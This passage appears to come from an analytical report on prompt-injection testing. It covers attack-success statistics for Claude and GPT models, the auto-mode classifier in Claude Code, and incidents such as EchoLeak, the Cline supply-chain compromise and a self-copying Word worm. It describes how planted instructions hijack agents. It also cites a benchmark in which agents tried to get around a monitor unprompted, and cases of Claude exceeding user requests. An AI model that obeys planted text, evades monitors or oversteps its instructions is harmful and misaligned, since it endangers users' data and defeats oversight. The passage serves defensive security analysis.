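| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

Other mixtures would fit too, and a scenario that resisted these attacks might fall to a new one. But in any mixture, an attacker's chances depend on the agent, so no attacker faces the average success rate of 4.7% on every attempt. Repeating the same kind of attack gains little against a resistant agent, while an attacker facing one of the weak agents in this model would have a 90% chance of success within 30 attempts.

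GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern on the IPI benchmark. Its attack success rate is 3.1% for a single attempt. If all scenarios were equally weak, the rate would rise to 38% within 15 attempts, but the observed rate is 20.0%.

Opus 5 is an extreme case. In July, Anthropic tested how well the model resisted attacks while operating a computer through its screen. Shade, an automated attack tool made by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, about 15 of the attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them were in the same scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% there and zero in the other 13, and an attacker who can choose a target will look for the weak one.

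Even the 0.54% depended on the settings. Anthropic's July card also listed 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking, again with one scenario broken. Gray Swan later found that thinking had been on by mistake in those runs. With the setting corrected, the September rate was 3.57%, and the attacker broke 4 of the 14 scenarios. (The September runs also allowed some requests to pass to an older model.)

Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get 200 attempts, but attackers can practise where the defender can't see them. OpenAI showed this when it let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy before attacking the real machine, where it achieved all three of its goals. It cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another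 customer's order.

### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

The Opus 5 card describes a browser test in which Anthropic ran the model in Claude Cowork, an agent product, in 129 test environments kept out of training. Professional testers' attacks got ten attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, at least one attack worked in 11 of the environments. No attack worked in any of them when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which checks incoming text for hidden instructions and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions.

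The result impressed the press, though The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* pointed out that the rate was zero only with auto mode on. The effect of auto mode is clearer in the results for Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, attackers broke that model in 81 of the 129 environments when it used extended thinking, and with auto mode they broke it in one. A difference between zero and one in 129 could easily be chance, so this test can't show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 with auto mode on.

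A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each scenario has the same unknown chance *p* of being broken. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

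$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. The test is therefore consistent with attackers succeeding in anywhere from none to one in 43 scenarios of this kind.

The ten attempts in each scenario are not independent tests. The user's task and the planted attack's surroundings stay the same, so if the first attempt fails, the second is more likely to fail too. Counting all 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 scenarios would lower the limit to 0.23%, but that calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Anthropic also recorded zero successful attacks in a second run with the model's thinking turned off, but that run used the same 129 scenarios, so it doesn't double the sample.

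A small test can show no failures and still not rule out a high failure rate. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack in the 14 computer-use scenarios, and Anthropic wrote that the model had "fully saturated" the benchmark. With zero failures in 14 scenarios, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 19%. A developer would need about 30,000 independent scenarios with no failures to lower that limit to one in 10,000. Writing that many different, realistic scenarios would be very hard, which is one reason testing alone seldom satisfies people who want near-certainty.

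### A stronger attacker, two months later

The limit from the rule of three, like the email filter's 99.9%, applies only to attacks from the same source as the tested ones, no matter how many attacks the test included. The coding tests of Opus 5 show how much this can matter.

In July, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic ran it on the same scenarios. Probes are filters that inspect incoming text for hidden instructions. All figures are for Opus 5 with extended thinking.

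| Attacker and date | Attempts that worked, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that worked, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shade, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Original Shade, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The July rate came from 8,000 attempts. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of less than 0.2 percentage points. Two months later the rate was above 90%. Such a large change was possible because the margin of error covers only random variation among attacks of one kind.

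In the September tests with the original attacker, the success rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68% because Anthropic's classifiers sent 57% of the answered requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. This rerouting can't explain the 90.93% rate, since Anthropic reports that the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 directly.

Anthropic calls the stronger test a useful stress test with a "highly permissive threat model", because Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on. Shade had also trained on the 40 scenarios in July, so there is equally good reason not to read either 0.56% or 90.93% as a forecast of what will happen to Opus 5's users.

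Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the stronger attacker, but attacks still succeeded 56.87% of the time. Every success came from a request that the classifiers had passed to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted the attack in all of them. If those requests were a random sample, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate near 0.1%. But they were only the requests that the classifiers had let through, and the attacks in the requests passed to Opus 4.8 may have been more dangerous. The result also shows why developers should test the complete product, because a safeguard against misuse for hacking was sending requests to a model that was less able to resist prompt injection.

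### Cherny's claims and Schneier's comment

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, was more excited by these results than by any of Opus 5's other scores. Willison (2026) quoted him as calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and "very hard to prompt inject successfully". According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny added that attacks drop to "~0" when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes and auto mode in Claude Code.

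Anthropic's system card supports a narrower version of the first claim. It describes Opus 5 as the most robust Opus-class model, and Opus 5 had the best score on the IPI benchmark. But Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had already released, did better in the July coding test, where 0.31% of attack attempts succeeded against it, compared with 0.56% against Opus 5. In the browser test without safeguards, the attack success rates with thinking were 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 3.70% for Opus 5.

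The evidence for "~0" is also narrower than the claim. The zero comes from browser scenarios in Claude Cowork. The card's coding tests of prompt injection used probes without auto mode, and attackers still broke 4 of the 40 scenarios. Cherny spoke in July, before the stronger attacker's results appeared. His statement was a fair summary of good scores, but users could easily have taken it as a prediction about attackers who hadn't tried yet.

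Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, was more careful about what the scores meant. He wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible "in the general case", but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". A reader objected that the paper he had linked to was about jailbreaks and didn't prove the impossibility claim. Schneier's earlier essay with Raghavan had overstated the case in the same way. His second point fits the evidence well, as long as "specific cases" means specific attacks as well as specific products.

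### Six thousand emails to one assistant

The public challenge that surprised Willison, in which about 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret, tested a single deployed assistant. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than any in the July table, and its instructions prohibited it from revealing credentials, changing its own files, running code or sending data elsewhere at an email's request. Willison reported that the challenge used $500 worth of tokens and that the volume of incoming mail got a Google account suspended.

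If the 6,000 emails were independent attempts, the rule of three would put the chance of success below 0.05% per email. They almost certainly weren't independent, because people borrow familiar tricks and reword their own failed attempts. If the emails contained only 100 distinct ideas, the upper limit for a new idea of the same general sort would be about 3%.

All 6,000 emails also went to the same assistant with the same secret and the same four rules. In the benchmarks, some scenarios resisted hundreds of attempts while others failed quickly, and this assistant may have been one of the resistant ones. Opus 4.6 was much weaker when it operated a computer through the screen, which the email challenge alone gave little reason to expect. VentureBeat reported that attackers succeeded there on 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, though no attack worked in one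 coding test.

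## A release decision examined: automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran most commands or changed a file. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks the riskier actions, and the user sees few prompts. Users could already choose auto mode before then. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a preview began on 24 March and the general release followed on 10 July. By November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

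Anthropic defended the change by comparing the classifier's failure rates with those of the users it would replace. Twelve days after the change took effect, a security researcher published an attack that got past the classifier.

### How auto mode decides

Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without anyone's approval, since the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is itself a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

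1. A probe scans each file or web page that Claude opens. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack Claude, the probe adds a warning to it.
2. When Claude proposes an action, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer counts.
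4. Claude learns why the classifier blocked an action and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the material Claude has read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier never reads the file, so the instruction can't influence it directly, and it can still detect that the user didn't ask to send passwords anywhere. CaMeL also keeps untrusted text away from the part that makes decisions, but its last check is ordinary code, whereas auto mode relies on a model's judgement.

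### The study of human reviewers

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention. They were more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude showed them for approval. Many had also given up on reviewing commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

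To test how well human approval catches dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

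Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, so keeping this kind of human review as a second check would have added almost nothing.

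Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made them worse, but it can't fully explain why they approved so many, since even fresh testers approved about five in six.

Developers working on their own code may be more careful than paid testers because they have more to lose, but they would have to be far more careful to change the conclusion. Even if they refused dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would catch only 54% of them.

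I would be easy to read too much into the 89%, though.

The research company inserted the commands, so they probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. That makes them easy to catch for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Nobody had designed the commands to fool the classifier.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

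But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Without the real flagging rates, nobody can work out which mode had the higher overall rate of serious harm.

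### What the classifier misses

In March, Anthropic had published a less flattering result from 52 real cases, collected by its engineers, in which Claude, trying to be helpful, attempted something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. Auto mode missed 17% of them, a figure Anthropic called "the honest number". With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

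Anthropic could have had a lower miss rate. It reported results for the quick first judgement alone and for the full process:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Artificial data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full process | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage spares users many needless interruptions but lets through more than twice as much overreach. A security engineer might object to this tradeoff, but a control that blocks one harmless action in twelve would probably lead many users to go back to skipping permissions altogether.

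In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and Claude might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

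A test with harder cases produced a much higher miss rate. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside experiment that placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. Some of these never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't send it ordinary edits inside the project. Among the kinds of action that do reach it, the miss rate was still 70%. Because the experiment used deliberately ambiguous cases, the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but it suggests that auto mode performs badly when a user's permission is unclear.

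Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that worked, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen while making its changes, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If 12 in every 100 of these attacks had got through before, about eight would get through now. The improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks that Apollo shared. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

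### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as the theft of data or money, and ran each one ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Anthropic reports that none of "the 720 attack attempts" succeeded against the three models, but it is unclear whether each model faced 720 attempts or the three shared them. The design implies 720 each, since 72 times ten is 720. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with this. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, its attack success rate was 5.83% with automatic review and 19.03% with full access, which correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720.

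The rule of three gives two different upper limits for each Claude model:

- If all 720 attempts count as independent, the limit is 3/720, or about 0.4%.
- If only the 72 scenarios count, the limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

The second reading is safer because, as in the browser test of Opus 5, repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, so we learn little from them about a scenario outside the 72 tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 successes could have come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as five, and a buyer would want to know which. Testing three Claude models doesn't add scenarios either, because all three faced the same 72.

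The test also can't show how much auto mode helped. With all permission checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all the resistance in this test came from the models. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. With auto mode on, there were none, a difference that could easily be chance.

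Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the test, which is fair for comparing products. But nobody revised the attacks after seeing how Opus 5 or auto mode responded, so even the 4% limit doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts to those responses.

### Willison's doubts and Rehberger's attack

Some of Anthropic's staff claimed more than the test results showed. Cat Wu told Willison in an interview before the change that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked afterwards that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", a reference to Willison's rule.

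In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but pointed out that it had allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. He wanted more independent confirmation of the results. He worried less about Claude's accidents than about prompt injection, and wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect a user whose agent follows a software package's normal-looking setup instructions and installs a second, malicious package. He had predicted a disaster in coding agent security for 2026 and wrote that he hoped to be wrong.

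On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, published a test in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He asked Claude Code to summarise a website he had prepared, and code of his choosing ran on the computer. He put the success rate at 60% to 80% and stressed that the sample was small. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of a second attack worked in three of five and four of five.

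Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, so the percentages mean little. But 15 runs were enough to show that Rehberger's method worked. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked that command.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with Rehberger that agents at risk of attack need a sandbox. Three days later he added an objection from a reader on the forum Lobste.rs that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because Claude had never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. The attacker had arranged the files around Claude so that a reasonable action had a harmful effect, and Willison suggested calling this a "confused environment attack".

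The objection matters for judging Anthropic's claim, because even an accurate test of resistance to hidden instructions could miss this attack. It matters much less to the user, whose computer runs the attacker's code either way.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and did not treat it as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, the company's position was that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that users should rely on isolation and network restrictions for security. The company did not expect the classifier to catch an attack made of individually harmless steps.

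A version of Claude Code released soon afterwards, on 1 September, stopped automatically approving several kinds of action, including fetching cloud credentials and bypassing network restrictions, unless the user had marked them as expected. It also began asking the user once before Claude first read a file outside the working folders. The release notes didn't describe either change as a fix for Rehberger's attack, and Crosley found no basis for assuming that the changes would have stopped it.

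### Tired reviewers and determined attackers

Anthropic's main claim is that auto mode catches more dangerous actions than a typical user does. The tester study supports this claim well. Rehberger's attack hardly weakens it, because each step looked reasonable and a user reading the same prompts might well have approved each one.

Rehberger and Willison ask whether someone who studies auto mode can get past it. Showing that auto mode performs better than tired reviewers doesn't help answer that question, but a single working attack would show that someone can.

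The line between accidents and attacks is not always clear, because an agent may look for ways around a control. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a September benchmark of 50 tasks that each require an operation forbidden by a monitor. The agents knew about the monitor, and nobody told them to evade it. Given three tries, agents attempted to get around it on up to 98% of tasks and succeeded on up to 88%. The benchmark didn't test auto mode, but the result is a reason not to assume that a low miss rate will hold when a control blocks something an agent needs to do to finish its task.

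A sandbox would limit what Rehberger's code could reach, however it came to run. If the sandbox contains no passwords and blocks unknown addresses, the code can't read the user's passwords or send them to a stranger. But a sandbox can't replace the classifier. If a developer lets Claude update a shared code repository, Claude might misunderstand a request and delete a colleague's work there. The sandbox would allow the connection because the job requires it, but a classifier may still detect that nobody asked for the deletion.

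Sandboxes also reduce permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an 84% reduction from Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which blocks network access by default. But sandboxes take work to maintain, because developers have to configure each new tool and many ordinary jobs need the network. The tests in the August announcement didn't compare auto mode with and without a sandbox, so they don't establish whether the extra protection would be worth that work.

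Anthropic's advice on using a sandbox with auto mode has varied. In May, it described auto mode as one layer of protection "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one", though users have to switch the sandbox on separately. In September, its *Choose a permission mode* listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", with a sandbox as an additional defence.

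## Attacks on deployed products and the incident record

Rehberger tested his attack on Claude Code himself, using a website he had built for the test, so no customer lost anything. Much of what the public knows about prompt injection in commercial products comes from researchers who, like him, find a vulnerability, tell the vendor and publish later. Confirmed victims are much rarer than these reports, either because few people are attacking or because few victims notice.

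### EchoLeak, Cline and the Word worm

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by emailing an employee, even if the employee never opened the email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it, look up confidential information and put it into a web request that the attacker could see. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* explains that attackers could send several emails on common subjects, such as staff onboarding, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve one. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Copilot's filter for catching prompt injections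 and its rules restricting links and images.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May, about four months after its discovery, and customers didn't have to do anything. Its June advisory rated the flaw critical and called it "AI command injection", as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported. Microsoft knew of no customers whose data had been stolen this way.

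The attack on Cline, a free coding agent, reached users. In early 2026, Cline's developers used another agent, built on Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its public GitHub page. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could put instructions to the sorting agent in a report's title, and from there work towards the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions. Khan reported this privately on 1 January, got no answer and published on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within an hour, but when it replaced its credentials, it left an exposed one working.

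On 17 February, somebody used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. OpenClaw isn't malicious software, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute a program that stole passwords.

The third attack spreads through ordinary Word documents. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, hid instructions in a document as white, eight-point text. A reader doesn't see them, but Word removes colour and font size before passing the text to Copilot. If someone uses the document as a source for a new report, Copilot may follow the instructions and, for example, halve the report's figures. It may also copy the hidden text into the report, which can then infect the next one.

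IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes an earlier self-copying prompt, which researchers built and tested on ChatGPT, Gemini and an open model. Måløy's version worked in an office suite that millions of people use. It copies itself only when someone drafts from an infected document, so it would probably spread more slowly than a worm that spreads without user action.

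Måløy reported the behaviour to Microsoft on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. In early April, a new version of Copilot's editing feature stopped the attack as he had first worded it, but iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that he got it working again by rewording it. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that two attempted fixes had failed by the time Måløy published on 28 July. He had waited 144 days, and there was still no general fix.

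### What a patch can repair

Security researchers and vendors have a settled routine for handling a flaw:

1. The finder reports it to the vendor privately, usually with a deadline (often 90 days) after which the finder will publish.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw and confirms it.
3. An authorised organisation, often the vendor itself, gives it a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
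4. The vendor releases a fix.
5. The vendor and the finder publish the details, including a severity score out of ten and the affected versions. Customers can then check whether they have a safe version.

EchoLeak went through the full vulnerability-handling process as CVE-2025-32711, but it did not fit the catalogue's format well. GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-32711*, lists the affected version as a dash. Copilot is an online service that Microsoft can change at any time, so customers have no version number to check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3, while the US government's vulnerability database scored it at 7.5.

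The catalogue's categories also come from older software. VulDB's *Microsoft 365 Word Copilot command injection* lists a different Copilot flaw under "command injection", a category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in their input. In SQL injection, the dangerous character might be a quotation mark. Måløy's instructions were ordinary sentences and contained no special character for Microsoft to neutralise.

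This makes step 4 much harder. A parameterised query works whatever an attacker types, but blocking one wording of a prompt injection may not stop the next, as Måløy found within weeks. Step 2 is also harder, because a model may follow a hidden instruction on some runs but not others.

A vendor can reliably repair the ordinary code around the model, especially the routes by which data can leave. Copilot has needed several such repairs. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw that let a phishing email make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, using invisible characters. The user still had to click the link, but the later EchoLeak attack needed no click. Rehberger then found another set of Copilot flaws, including one that leaked data through a web page preview. Microsoft patched them as CVE-2026-24299, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365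 at DEF CON*.

In an attack called ShadowLeak, a crafted email made the Deep Research feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT search a user's Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's web address.

| Attack | Found or reported | Fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, hidden data in a link | February 2024 | July 2024 | about 5 months |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | about 4 months |
| ShadowLeak | June 2025 | early August 2025 | about 2 months |
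| Cline's sorting agent | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | 39 days |
| Word worm | 6 March 2026 | no general fix by 28 July | more than 144 days |

Måløy's attack may have taken longest to fix because it doesn't need to send data out. It changes a document that Copilot is supposed to change, so Microsoft can't block it without removing the feature. Cline, by contrast, could remove its sorting agent because a person can sort problem reports instead.

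The series of Copilot repairs resembles the cycle of finding and patching flaws that Anderson's panel criticised. Still, each repair closed a route by which data could leave the product, and there are far fewer such routes than ways to word a request.

Some flaws in agents are ordinary software bugs. The security firm Manifold Security found that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail by faking a mouse click, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real. A developer can add that check, so the usual routine for handling software flaws works for such bugs.

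Disclosure deadlines also work less well when the flaw is a tendency of the model. Finders insist on deadlines because vendors delay. In Cline's case, publication achieved in an hour what 39 days of private messages had not. But if the vendor doesn't know how to fix the flaw, publication warns users without giving them a fix to install, and it gives attackers an idea. As a compromise, Måløy described how his attack worked but withheld the exact text.

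### First in the vote, twelfth in the record

OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of security risks many developers use as checklists, published its third list for applications built on language models in August 2026. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in both earlier editions. For the first time, OWASP also compared its experts' votes with a collection of incidents, and prompt injection ranked twelfth among the risks in that collection.

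RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) describes a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough information to label. The incidents come from CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV, which list software flaws, and from AIAAIC, which collects incidents and controversies involving AI.

The expert ranking came from a survey of about 29 practitioners. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of experts developed the list, but most presumably contributed in other ways. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the survey counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so the first place mostly reflects what practitioners believe.

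RockCyber measures the agreement between the two rankings with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The result was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree moderately or no better than chance. More incidents probably wouldn't narrow the interval much, because the comparison covers only a few risk categories.

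Even a perfect count wouldn't show how often criminals succeed with prompt injection. Three of the four databases mainly record flaws, most of which nobody is known to have exploited. EchoLeak, which has no known victims, would count as one entry, as would a flaw that someone had used to steal from a thousand companies.

Incident counts also depend on the labels used. A person classifying EchoLeak could reasonably call it prompt injection, after its cause, or disclosure of sensitive information, after its effect. The Cline attack began with a prompt injection and ended with a tampered software release, which many people would file under "supply chain". If each incident gets only one label, some cases involving prompt injection will be counted under other categories. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) notes that prompt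 injection bears on six of the ten categories in OWASP's separate list for agents.

### Why the count might be low

OWASP attributes the low count to defenders' efforts: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted from its report in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This is plausible for the newest models, which resist most of the attacks that testers try. It's harder to believe of earlier defences, since Nasr and colleagues beat all twelve that they attacked in 2025. Those defences could still have kept the count low if real attackers rarely adapted to them, but then the attackers' failure to adapt would explain the low count as much as the defences would.

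Some evidence suggests that attackers exist and have modest aims. Microsoft found many real attempts to plant recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. A "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, for example, might carry a hidden instruction to remember a particular company as the best cloud provider. The makers of these buttons wanted sales, and the person who took over Cline's releases installed a harmless program. Criminals may also see little reason to learn a new technique while stolen passwords and ordinary phishing still work. If so, the number of incidents could rise quickly once prompt injection becomes the easier way to make money.

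Poor detection has the best-understood mechanism. In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the data left from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the logs of the victim's browser or company network. RockCyber points out that a hijacked agent also appears to be working normally, because it produces fluent output and no error messages. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, described attacks that were made easier by the list of permitted commands. The agent already had approval for everything it needed, so a log of such an attack would show it running approved commands.

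The incident record also has gaps because a CVE entry needs a specific flaw in a specific product, and vendors sometimes don't accept that there is one. Anthropic, for example, closed Rehberger's report about auto mode without treating it as a vulnerability. Advisory counts also depend on how conscientious a project is. Help Net Security lists 57 published security advisories for the workflow tool n8n and 22 for Claude Code, but a project with none may not be looking for flaws. New European rules on reporting exploited flaws took effect in September 2026, although Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, describes them as aimed elsewhere.

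The number of entries in the record is roughly a product:

$$\text{entries} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, 1% succeed, and victims detect and report every success. The record gains ten entries. It also gains ten if attackers make 100,000 attempts, 1% succeed, victims detect a tenth of those, and a tenth of the detected cases become public. The second world has had 1,000 successful attacks and the first has had ten. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

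A company that loses a large payment or its main database will investigate, and someone usually hears about it. The small number of publicly known disasters is therefore fair evidence that prompt injection hasn't yet caused large-scale destruction or theft that victims notice, but weak evidence about harm that is easier to miss, such as quietly copied email. Visibility may also partly explain why misinformation ranked near the top in the incident record even though practitioners put it near the bottom of the list, since a person can see a wrong answer.

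### Normalization of deviance

Rehberger thinks that a quiet incident record is itself dangerous. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025), he borrowed a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, which the design didn't allow for. Each time the crew returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Challenger launched on a very cold morning, and a seal failed, killing all seven people on board.

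Rehberger argues that companies are doing something similar with AI agents. They know that a model's output is unreliable and that hostile text can steer it. They give the agents a little more access, and when no attack follows, they take that as a sign of security.

The statistics support his warning about that inference. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if every launch had carried the same risk, 24 successes would have ruled out only a chance of disaster above about 12% per flight. The cold made that launch different from the earlier ones, much as attackers who adapt make future emails different from past ones.

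But "normalization of deviance" is an easy charge to make after an accident. Organisations often accept known risks, and the ones that turn out fine get little attention. The shop that tolerates a few wrong refunds under a daily limit has made a reasonable decision. Vaughan's term fits better when people keep loosening a limit only because nothing went wrong last time. Anthropic ran tests before it made auto mode the default, so the term doesn't fit that decision well, whatever the tests' weaknesses. It is a better description of the quarter of Claude Code sessions that started with permission checks off.

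The disaster that Willison predicted for 2026, while hoping to be wrong, was "a challenger disaster for coding agents security".
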